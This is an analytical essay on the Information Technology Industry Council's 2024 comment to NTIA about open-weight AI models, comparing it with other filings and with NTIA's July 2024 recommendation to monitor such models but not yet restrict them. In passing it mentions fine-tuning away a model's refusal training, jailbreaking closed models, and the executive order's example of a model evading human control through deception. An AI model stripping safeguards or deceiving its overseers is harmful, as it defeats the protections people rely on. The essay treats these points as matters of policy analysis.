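# The Information Technology Industry Council's 2024 comment to NTIA on open model weights

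## The government's request for comment and the association that answered

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies, based in Washington, D.C. In March 2024 it answered a request for comment (RFC) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. An RFC is a federal agency's published invitation to the public to answer questions in writing, and NTIA used this one to ask whether powerful AI models need special rules when anyone can download them. ITI opposed new restrictions and argued for a risk-based approach, in which obligations depend on how much harm a model or use could do, whether or not anyone can download the model. In July 2024 NTIA advised the President to monitor powerful downloadable models but not to restrict them for now.

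### What a developer gives away with the weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The stored numbers it uses in those calculations are its weights. Training software feeds the model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. This is the costly part of building a model, and a person who has the finished weights can skip it, as NTIA (2024) pointed out when it announced its inquiry.

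The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and lets others use the model only through a website, app or programming interface. Developers can also choose an option in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, widening access in stages, or attaching a license that forbids certain uses, though such licenses can be hard to enforce. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the inquiry, describes three consequences of making weights public.

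Other people can modify the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new data, such as text in a language that the original training left out. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power and skill than training from scratch. It can also remove safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and whoever removes them can share the altered copy. Safeguards on closed models can fail too, since users get around them with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaking") and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. But the developer of a closed model can screen what users send to it. NTIA judged that such defenses do not work reliably once the weights are public.

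The developer also loses control of the model and cannot recall it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who already have them can still share them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could remove the files.

Users can also run the model privately, on their own machines or on rented ones. This lets a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential data to the developer, but it also means the developer cannot see a fraudster using it. Very large models are a little easier to take down because they usually need commercial data centers, which can receive legal takedown requests, while a small model can run on a private computer.

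### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. Much of the later argument depends on the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (here meaning the weights), and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

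The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, across a wide range of targets;
- permitting a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

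A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards against these uses. That clause is important for open weights because users may be able to train the safeguards away and use the model without them. The parameter count is a weaker part of the definition. NTIA read it as a minimum of ten billion parameters. It conceded that this put many highly capable open-weight models outside the scope of its report, and that newer small models can match older large ones.

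Under section 4.2 of Biden's order, the Commerce Department was to require companies building potential dual-use foundation models to report on their training runs, their safety tests and the protection of their weights. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³. But section 4.6, on widely available weights, imposed no duties on companies. It started from the premise that releasing weights can bring both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and it gave the department 270 days to do two things.

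The department was to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about the risk that people fine-tune released models or remove their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research (including AI safety research), and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both. It was then to send the President a report with recommendations. NTIA, whose head is an assistant secretary of Commerce, was responsible for the work, in consultation with the Secretary of State. The 270 days, counted from the signature, ended on 26 July 2024.

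### Nine questions and thirty days

NTIA staff held a listening session with non-profit groups in February 2024, which the Open Source Initiative's *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) describes as a precursor to the formal request for comment. The agency launched the request on 21 February and published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. Comments were due by 27 March.

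The request for comment contained nine numbered questions, most of them with several parts. NTIA first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether the definition should depend on how many people have the weights, with 10,000 entities or a million as possible thresholds. It also asked how long after a closed model is deployed an open model of similar performance tends to appear. If the delay is short, today's closed models give an early view of what anyone will soon be able to download.

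NTIA next asked about the risks of open weights compared with closed ones, the benefits of open weights, and the difference it makes when developers also release training data or code. It asked which tests could reveal the risks of a release beforehand, and whether there is any way to regain control of weights that are already out, at what cost, and how reliably. It also asked about licenses, competition and the lessons of open-source software.

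Question 7 was about government. In part (d), the part most directly at issue in ITI's comment, NTIA asked what role the US government should take in setting metrics for risk, creating standards for best practices, and "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". Other parts concerned hosting services and whether they should carry models that fail certain safety standards. In question 8, NTIA asked whether a computing threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would remain a useful measure of risk in the long term. In the last question, it asked for anything it had missed.

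NTIA gave commenters only thirty days. On 14 March, four trade groups asked for at least 60 more in a joint letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024). The groups were the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Enterprise Cloud Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. ITI did not sign the letter. NTIA refused the request. The Chamber complained about the refusal in its own response to the RFC, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *240327 Comments Dual Use Foundation AI NTIA Final* (2024), and warned that businesses could now give only limited feedback.

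The complaint has some merit, but the agency had little time to spare. Sixty more days would have moved the deadline to 26 May, two months before the report was due at the White House. Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, spoke publicly of a "tight deadline" in remarks reported in CDO Magazine's *NTIA seeks feedback on risks and benefits of open weight AI models*. On 5 April, NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments despite the short window.

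### What a comment could do

A federal agency making a binding rule normally publishes a draft, takes comments on it, and has to respond to the significant ones. A company that thinks the agency ignored its evidence can go to court. The Chamber raised a similar concern in its filing, warning that NTIA risked "ignoring issues or data raised in the comment process".

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and section 4.6 called only for advice, not a rule. Commenters had no draft to amend, and if NTIA recommended restrictions, someone else with the legal power to impose them would have to act. Commenters could hope to influence how the agency framed the problem by supplying facts and definitions, or by showing that a proposal had wide support or opposition. In the notice, NTIA invited "specific actionable proposals, rationales, and relevant facts" and let commenters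 skip questions.

NTIA wrote that it based its report and findings "in large part" on the feedback it had received, which included two public events as well as the written comments. The comments therefore mattered collectively, but we can't tell which of the 332 changed anyone's mind. When several organizations ask for the same thing and the agency then does it, none of them can claim sole credit. Similarities between what ITI asked for in March and what NTIA recommended in July are thus weak evidence that ITI's comment caused the recommendations.

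### Marginal risk

The idea of marginal risk recurred throughout the proceeding. It is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose. For example, a downloadable model might write a convincing fraudulent email, but withholding its weights prevents very little of that harm if a closed chatbot will write the same email or a criminal can copy one from the internet. Marginal risk is the expected harm if the weights are public minus the expected harm if they are not, all else being equal. A high estimate of the first is therefore not enough to show that marginal risk is high without an estimate of the second.

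The term became part of this debate through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others. The paper proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk and applied it to existing studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. It found that the research of the time was insufficient to show how much open models added to what people could already do with older technology. Readers can take this lack of evidence as a reason to hold off on restrictions or as a reason to measure the risk.

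NTIA's notice cites an earlier policy brief by Bommasani and colleagues, from December 2023. In its second question, NTIA followed the logic of marginal risk without using the term, asking how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and those of "other types of software systems and information resources." Davidson used the term in public when he asked how the "marginal risks" from foreign adversaries compared with those from closed models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the agency to focus on marginal risk, and in July NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed on the approach. It based its own analysis on the idea, with a three-condition test.

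People who agree to measure a model's added risk against a baseline can still disagree about what the baseline should be. If each new release is compared only with what is already available, it may look only slightly riskier than the last, but over many releases these small increases can add up to a large one. NTIA seems to have recognized this problem. It cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of open and closed models both need managing.

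### The association

ITI entered 2024 with AI at the top of its published policy priorities, ahead of privacy, cybersecurity and supply chains, MeriTalk reported. Its president and chief executive, Jason Oxman, in effect called for a year of action regardless of the election. Members pay for this work through dues. The consulting firm Accenture was a member in 2024, and its *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists $250,000 in dues to ITI for that year, of which $43,750 counted as lobbying.

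Mike Flynn, a senior vice president and counsel at ITI, told the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026 that the association represents 80 companies, including chipmakers and chip designers, leading frontier AI labs, cloud providers and application developers (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). The membership may have been different when ITI submitted its comment in 2024.

Besides filing comments, ITI lobbies in Washington. A *Lobbying Report* (2024) signed on 22 April 2024, which gives ITI's street address and names Flynn among the lobbyists, lists AI among the issues and NTIA among the agencies contacted. So does the next quarter's *Lobbying Report* (2024). The forms also cover many other issues the association was working on at the time, from tax and trade to immigration and radio spectrum. Because they group many issues and agencies together, they do not establish that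 anyone from ITI discussed open weights with NTIA outside the comment process.

ITI also hires outside lobbying firms. One of them, Tiber Creek Group, earned $50,000 in the first quarter of 2024 for lobbying on issues including trade and workforce development, according to ProPublica. That fee is only part of ITI's lobbying spending. The association's political action committee, which raises money for election campaigns, is small. It had spent $63,652 in the 2024 election cycle by 30 June, according to ProPublica's *Information Technology Industry Council Political Action Committee (Iti Pac)*.

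ITI does support some government involvement in AI. Axios (2024) reported that in October 2024 ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation led a letter asking Congress to authorize the US AI Safety Institute by law before the end of the year. In his 2026 testimony, Flynn asked Congress to write the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and give it more money to assess frontier models.

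ITI's members have different stakes in open weights, depending on their business. A lab that sells access to a closed model could easily accept limits on releasing weights, and might even gain from them. A cloud company that rents out computers for running open-weight models could lose business, and a small application developer could lose a cheap supply of models to build on. Flynn told the senators that a regulation on AI models would also change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centers, which would in turn affect the market for chips. An association that represents all of these firms has good reason to look for a position that does not depend on whether a model is open or closed.

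## ITI's case and how it compares with other filings

The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* briefly summarizes filings from nonprofits and companies. According to its summary, ITI argued that the government should take a risk-based approach to open models because not all models pose the same degree of risk. ITI also argued that the whole AI value chain, meaning the firms and people who develop, adapt, host, deploy and use a model, is responsible for managing risk.

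The summary of ITI's filing is a single sentence, with no evidence for either point and no wording on restrictions, so we can't tell from it whether ITI opposed limits on all open-weight models or would have accepted them for a few. The Open Source Initiative also promotes open-source software and filed its own comment, which may have affected what it chose to highlight. Still, both points are claims about how rules should work, and we can examine their implications.

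### What a risk-based rule would allow

Suppose one downloadable model translates recipes and another could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Their difference in risk is a good reason to oppose a blanket limit on open weights, which would treat the two alike, but it is no reason to let the developer of the nerve-agent model publish its weights. To rule out restrictions altogether, a commenter would also have to argue that no open-weight model is that dangerous or soon will be, or that withholding the weights would not make anyone safer. Both are factual claims about marginal risk, and a commitment to risk-based rules doesn't establish either.

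Other commenters started from the same premise but came closer to supporting restrictions. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wanted the government to set risk categories such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk", with thresholds and with countermeasures based on a model's test results. But it worried that overly restrictive policies would concentrate the market. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised against export controls on dual-use models for now. In a passage that NTIA quotes, however, it said the risks from biologically capable open models were grave enough that the government should prepare such controls.

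An appendix to NTIA's July report uses a grid to show how a risk-based rule could include restrictions. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a specialized master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the materials or access to that class of models. If the same person would have to go through a heavily regulated supplier, the suggested response is to do nothing. NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as proposed thresholds.

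In that grid, the option of restricting models covers closed models as well as open weights. A rule can therefore treat open and closed models alike, as ITI's approach would, and still keep some weights off the internet. We can infer very little about which restrictions ITI would accept from its support for a risk-based approach.

### Sharing responsibility for a model that nobody can recall

Much of the harm a model can do depends on where people use it. A hospital that adapts a model to sort patients by urgency knows its patients and can test the result on its own records, which the model's developer can't do. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, told the agency that openness gives people close to the deployment more control over what a model can do. Databricks, a data and AI company, went further and wanted regulation to focus on consumer-facing and high-risk deployments and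 to place the obligations on the deployer.

In its own response, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) usefully distinguished the harms that a model's deployers do not want, such as a security hole in a model that a power company uses. CISA thought that creators and deployers could both reduce these harms by building in protections, and that responsibly developed open models were likely to be less prone to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public can't audit. Shared responsibility makes sense for these harms because everyone in the chain wants to prevent them and most can help do so.

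Deliberate misuse is different, because the person at the end of the chain who would have to take responsibility is the one who wants the harm. OpenAI gave the example of its work with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that with public weights, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the developer. The mechanism it described is real, though OpenAI sells access to closed models and so had a commercial interest in the argument.

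Others further down the chain may also undo a developer's precautions. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. Johns Hopkins pointed to Evo, a model that works with DNA sequences. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This work may have been harmless, but Johns Hopkins concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final" once the weights are public.

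The firms in the middle of the chain have some influence. GitHub, which hosts software projects, argued that most of what is posted online stays obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only when platforms help people find and share it. A host that declines to list a dangerous model could therefore deter casual users, though not determined ones.

Downstream firms can share responsibility for a model that its developer can't recall, but they can't take over the part that the developer gives up. Before release, the developer alone decides what data to train on, what to test for and whether to publish. Afterward it can do little except issue warnings and better versions. If responsibility should follow the ability to act, most of the developer's share applies before publication and could include not publishing a sufficiently dangerous model. ITI's argument about the value chain works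 well against a rule that would make developers answer for everything anyone later does with their models, but it is a much weaker reason to exempt the decision to release.

ITI has recognized that someone must divide up shared responsibility. ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks* reports on a separate ITI comment about the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on these models. ITI asked that the guidance address the "roles, responsibilities and capabilities" of the various actors in the value chain and identify where they can take responsibility. It also wanted a list of what organizations should disclose, and to whom. Capabilities matter because assigning a firm a duty to monitor misuse achieves nothing if the firm can't see the misuse.

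### Four other cases against restrictions

The Software Alliance (BSA), another trade association, was more direct than the summary of ITI's comment. It recommended that NTIA avoid restricting open models, base any policy on empirical evidence and encourage safeguards. NTIA quotes BSA as wanting specific policies considered "only as any marginal risk" becomes better understood, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a limit.

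BSA's approach is a sensible default when a mistake is easy to undo, but restricting too late is harder to undo than restricting unnecessarily. The government can lift an unnecessary restriction, although the loss of research and products in the meantime would matter. A late restriction applies only to models that are still unpublished. BSA's approach is therefore safest if good evidence is available before a dangerous model is published. It would have been stronger if BSA had explained how much evidence would be enough.

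The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) has about 375 members, including academic publishers, education technology firms and financial information companies. Like ITI, it asked for a risk-based approach. But SIIA also described openness as a gradient, with weights as one component that a developer can share to varying degrees. It wanted risk assessments to consider the degree and type of openness, thereby conceding that publishing weights can change a model's risk.

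Google, Intel and several civil society groups also described openness as a gradient or spectrum. The idea is usually used to argue against crude rules that sort models into open and closed, but a government that accepts it can also ask for measures short of a ban. The research organization RAND noted that structured access, such as letting researchers use a model through a programming interface, can provide many of the benefits of public weights with less of the risk. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out, however, that many academic labs lack the time, money and equipment to run such an interface. Anthony Barrett, who filed as an individual, wanted developers to start with a controlled release and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a sufficient time.

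The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was more concerned about how the law would separate dual-use models from all others. It wanted a clear distinction and warned that without one, only the richest American developers could still afford to build models in the open. A large company can pay lawyers to find out whether a vague rule covers its model, while a small team may decide not to publish. CCIA also seems to have expected binding rules to follow, since it wrote of "the ultimate rule" although Biden's order had asked only for a report with recommendations.

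The order's line is clear, but it misses some harmful uses. It depends partly on size, and Evo, with about seven billion parameters, falls below it. So does the largest version of the image generator Stable Diffusion available at the time, with about three billion, even though people had used altered versions of Stable Diffusion to make pornographic images resembling real people without their consent. Developers can check a parameter count in seconds, which gives CCIA the kind of rule it needs. A line based on tested abilities would catch more of the harm but would be harder for a small developer to apply.

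*Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, made the broadest case, arguing that restrictions would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing risk. It cited past debates over encryption as a warning. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption, but programmers abroad could write their own, and the government eventually relaxed most of the controls.

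The comparison with encryption is only partly convincing. A competent programmer can implement a published encryption method at almost no cost, whereas OpenAI spent around $100 million training GPT-4, so withholding weights can delay a rival in a way that withholding encryption software could not. But a well-funded foreign lab can train its own model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, reported that leading Chinese labs had copied Llama's design and Meta's way of training it to build models that performed about as well. One could cite this as proof that open releases help competitors, but it also suggests that withholding the weights alone would not have stopped these labs, since they were copying the method. RAND advised that anyone trying to control open models first consider which foreign actors could build an equivalent. The claim that restrictions would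 fail is therefore strongest for a capable state and much weaker for a small group that could never train such a model itself.

### How long the government would have to act

The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends that the government get better at monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable models will arrive, and that it keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Both recommendations are compatible with the idea that models differ in risk. The group disagreed with BSA and the Center for Data Innovation about whether the government should stop a release, but not about whether most models are harmless.

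Whether forecasting can work depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability and no open model matches it for a year and a half, officials have that long to study the problem and respond. The Center for AI Policy compared the benchmark scores of the leading open-weight and closed models and estimated a lag of about 1.5 years. The company Unlearn.AI estimated that open models trailed OpenAI's by six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the gap was closing. By its count, an open model approached GPT-2 after about 28 months, while Llama 2 rivaled GPT-3.5 after only about eight.

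These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the commenters measured different things. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when Llama 2 came out, so an open model could catch up with GPT-3.5 in eight months and still be well behind the best closed model. The gap to the best closed model is more useful for a warning system, since new dangerous abilities would probably appear in that model first. Meta told the agency that nobody could give a general estimate. EleutherAI said the main obstacle for open models was funding, which a few wealthy backers could withdraw at any time.

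In CNAS's filing, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) wrote that the lag could also grow because of rising costs and growing secrecy. As training costs rise, fewer organizations can afford to give a model away, and as closed labs publish less about their methods, others have to work out more for themselves. A long lag makes BSA's advice to wait for evidence less risky. It also makes the Center for AI Policy's plan more practical, because officials would have time to identify a high-risk model before anyone published a comparable one.

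### What an association with open and closed developers can say

Companies that filed their own comments could be much blunter than a broad association. Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open-weight family at the time, argued that the broad availability of American open models served the national interest. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged the agency to be wary of calls to treat open models differently, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. An association with such companies among its members can't easily repeat that accusation or endorse OpenAI's argument about hackers as a general case against open weights.

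Both of ITI's points avoid the difficulty. A closed developer can support a risk-based approach because it leaves room for limits on dangerous releases, and an open developer can support it because it rejects limits on openness as such. Shared responsibility means that no firm carries the whole burden. This would explain why the position is so general, but it doesn't prove that ITI chose it as a compromise, since people can also hold this view because they think it is right. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with a wider range of participants, also asked for measures proportionate to risk, whether the model was open or closed.

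ITI's requests to Congress two years later were similarly broad. In June 2026, Flynn asked senators to fund government testing that could inform decisions about both open and closed models. He also wanted action against foreign adversaries who copy closed American models through distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). Such action would protect the closed developers among ITI's members without limiting what its open developers may publish.

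These positions are in some tension. If an adversary endangers national security by approximating an American model from its answers, then publishing the weights of an equally capable model should worry the government at least as much, because the adversary gets the model itself. One can reply that distillation without permission takes something from a company, while publication is the owner's choice. That is a good reply if the concern is property, but it does little for the security argument, which depends on what the adversary ends up with.

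In July 2026, 25 companies urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, without an association speaking for them. Rigsby's *25 Tech Companies Urge U.S. Policymakers Not to Restrict Open-Weight AI Models* describes their letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The companies argued that open-weight AI should follow the path of open-source software and that broader access would strengthen American innovation. The signatories included Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. ITI is not among the nine signatories Rigsby names, which are all companies or, in Mozilla's case, a group with a nonprofit parent.

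A missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, since a company may stay off a letter because of its wording or timing. Still, a letter needs only the companies that agree with it, while an association has to find wording that its other members will tolerate. The letter's comparison with software is also limited in a way that matters for the value chain. Volunteers who find a flaw in open-source software can publish a fix, and most users will install it because the flaw threatens them, but someone who has stripped the safeguards from a model has no reason to reinstall them.

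## How NTIA weighed the evidence and what it recommended

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, four days after its deadline. Staff drew on the comments, the public events and existing research rather than running their own experiments, and most of the report's 286 endnotes refer to filings, academic papers or news stories. The findings are therefore limited by the studies available in early 2024, most of which examined models that were already public. NTIA acknowledged that the report gives "relatively little insight" into future releases.

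### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA turned the idea of marginal risk into a test. A risk or benefit counts only if it meets all three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights of a dual-use foundation model are public than when the developer keeps them.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
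3. It comes from models whose weights will become public in the future, over and above what people can do with weights that are already public.

NTIA thought the third condition mattered most for policies that restrict weights, because such policies work best on models that nobody has released yet.

For example, an unreleased model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would meet the test if closed services reliably refused to help, and if no search engine, small model, or large model already online could help as much. If either condition failed, withholding the new model's weights would prevent less harm.

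The test gives an odd result for one of the harms that NTIA documented best, the use of open-weight image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. This harm seems to meet the first condition. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on a set of photographs of the victim, while the developer of a closed model can block such requests. (The blocks sometimes fail. The fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.)

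But the harm largely fails to meet the second condition. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models people used for this abuse, has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's minimum. At the time, no text-to-image model with public weights had more than 10 billion parameters. The third condition is also an obstacle, because these weights are already public and a new release would count only if it made the abuse worse.

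NTIA nevertheless concluded that open models increase the marginal risk of this abuse. It could do so because its chapter on social harms uses the looser definition of marginal risk from Kapoor, Bommasani and their colleagues, which compares open models only with closed ones and with older technology. The agency acknowledged that the chapter extrapolates from models below its size limit.

The stricter test is still useful here because it correctly implies that a rule covering only models above 10 billion parameters would not help the victims, a point NTIA makes in its case against restrictions. But this follows from the size limit in Biden's order. It doesn't show that public weights are harmless, though the small number of risks that pass the test could easily give that impression.

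### What the evidence supported in 2024

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than they could already find on the internet. The evidence for this strong claim was thin. Johns Hopkins had told the agency that the few small studies so far had not tested models deliberately trained on relevant material, such as virology papers. Johns Hopkins also knew of no published test of how much biological design tools like Evo could help someone design a weapon. NTIA conceded that earlier evaluations might not cover every available model.

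NTIA had a better argument for caution about the size of the risk, which was that someone with a design for a weapon still needs laboratory equipment and practical skill to make the pathogen or chemical. It was more worried about biological design tools in one respect, because they can generate new information, while a chatbot mostly passes on what is already available. NTIA therefore wanted the discussion to include sufficiently capable tools of any size.

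NTIA called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other ways of deceiving people. Attackers already had free tools, such as the hacking software Metasploit, and might not bother to change their methods. NTIA described one reported case inconsistently. In the main text, it wrote that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, but in an endnote it wrote that the model "has already helped" them design tools for doing so.

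Defenders also benefit from open weights because they can adapt a model and run it privately. NTIA's example was Security-BERT, a model that detects cyber threats. NTIA concedes in an endnote that Security-BERT is also below the size limit, so a strict reading of the second condition would exclude this benefit along with the image abuse.

The geopolitical findings were also uncertain. A rival state that downloads American weights avoids the cost of training a comparable model, which undercuts US export controls on advanced chips. But foreign companies that build on American models may be less likely to use a competitor's, which gives the United States more influence over global norms. NTIA said it was unknown how much open weights add to a rival's military research. It also noted that the state-backed hackers in OpenAI's filing had used closed models, which suggests that adversaries may do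 so even when open ones are available.

NTIA expected open weights to help companies that build products on top of models, but to do little for competition among developers of the most advanced models, who need enormous computing power. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. A market with many products built on a few companies' free models might therefore look more competitive than it was.

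NTIA wrote that models were changing too fast to say whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the marginal benefits, either overall or in any one of these areas.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

The web summary of *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the final chapter of NTIA's report, lists three options: restrict the availability of weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness.

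Restrictions could range from a ban on publishing certain weights to export controls, licenses or a mandatory staged release. NTIA noted that restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and keep rival states from building on American models. But it also noted that they would make advanced models less transparent and hinder outside research, including safety research, and might drive investment and talent abroad. They would also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, though NTIA also cited an article disputing any such general right. NTIA expected narrow restrictions to have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

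Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and learn which risks were real, while researchers and companies kept the benefits of open weights. It would also be expensive. Companies would have to supply information, which would burden small ones more, and required disclosure could expose trade secrets. NTIA warned that a badly run program could use a lot of public money without reducing risk much.

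The government could also leave openness to the market or support it through subsidies and purchasing rules. Leaving it alone would burden developers least, and either approach could help small businesses and academic researchers. But NTIA thought either approach would limit the government's ability to understand new risks. If someone published a model that created a novel biological threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

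NTIA chose monitoring, partly because it leaves restrictions available for later, though not for models that developers release in the meantime.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting model weights at the time, and too little to show that restrictions would never be appropriate. Its publicity emphasized the first finding more. NTIA (2024) headlined its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", although in the text it advised only against "immediately restricting" weights. In a fact sheet the same day, NTIA (2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems".

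Supporters of openness welcomed the report. The advocacy group Public Knowledge said NTIA had correctly found that many supposed justifications for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised the report's attention to the benefits of openness for public safety, research and competition. Both readings are fair, but a lack of evidence of danger is only weakly reassuring when few people have looked for it. That is why NTIA's recommendations begin with collecting evidence.

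NTIA wanted the government to standardize tests and audits, do its own research and pay for research by others. It also wanted the government to decide which dual-use models need testing before their weights become public, and to publish the results where possible. Its strongest proposal was that the government encourage audits of certain closed models and, where it had the legal authority, require them, especially for models more capable than the best open ones. NTIA wanted these audits to learn what open models would soon be able to do.

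For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can buy a dangerous material. NTIA insisted that officials also consider benefits when setting thresholds.

The next step is to compare the evidence with the thresholds. NTIA wanted better measures for this than parameter counts, because a smaller model can outperform a larger one. In its example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, yet only the older model is large enough to meet the order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, computing power, tested abilities and the number of people using the model.

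Crossing a threshold would not automatically trigger a restriction. The government would consider acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, and NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any limit on access to models. Other measures might work better than restricting models, such as controlling a dangerous material, improving email filters against phishing or helping victims of AI-generated abuse.

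All of this requires qualified people, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. The agency was therefore recommending a system that mostly did not exist yet, and the case for waiting depended on that system being built.

### ITI's requests and the endnotes

ITI got what it wanted on restrictions, at least for now. But NTIA did not rule them out permanently, and it described in some detail how the government might come to impose them.

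NTIA and ITI largely agreed on a risk-based approach. NTIA called for "risk-specific" management, with separate indicators and thresholds for each risk, which fits ITI's argument that models do not all pose the same risk. But NTIA treated public weights as one factor that can raise a model's risk. If ITI meant that openness should not affect a developer's obligations, NTIA did not adopt that position.

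The report also reflects ITI's point about shared responsibility, as the Open Source Initiative summarized it. NTIA wanted measures "targeted appropriately across the AI value chain" and thought the most effective ones would often apply downstream of the weights. It still considered obligations for developers, including tests before release and possible compulsory audits. Some of ITI's members could have faced those audits even if they never published weights.

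None of the 286 endnotes cites ITI, though they cite several other business groups, including BSA, SIIA, CCIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the National Association of Manufacturers. This doesn't show that NTIA ignored ITI's filing, because the notes name only about fifty commenters and most of the 332 comments go uncited. Staff may have read a comment closely without quoting it.

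NTIA's notes make it harder to credit ITI with any particular recommendation. NTIA quoted seventeen filings in a single note to show that commenters supported the marginal-risk approach, but ITI's was not among them. Even a citation would not have proved that ITI influenced a recommendation, since NTIA also cited people whose advice it rejected.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

The main objection to NTIA's advice is that a government that waits for proof of harm may get it too late for a restriction to help, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. NTIA's plan included the better forecasting that the Center for AI Policy had asked for, but not the center's proposed limits on high-risk weights.

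NTIA accepted the premise and warned that, without better research and monitoring, evidence that would justify a restriction "might arise only after" developers had released the models. It proposed using leading indicators, which are measurements used to anticipate what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The most important is what closed models can do now. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time before open-weight models catch up.

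Suppose the runway is *L* months long. Testers need *d* months to discover the ability in the closed model, and officials need another *r* months to put a restriction into force. The restriction arrives in time only if

*d* + *r* < *L*.

Commenters estimated *L* at about six months to a year and a half. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days, or about nine months, to produce only advice on open weights. At that pace, the shorter estimates leave no time to write a rule, let alone enforce it. A lag of eighteen months would leave some time, and Withers thought the lag might grow. Officials could also shorten *r* by choosing responses in advance, which is a good reason for NTIA's thresholds.

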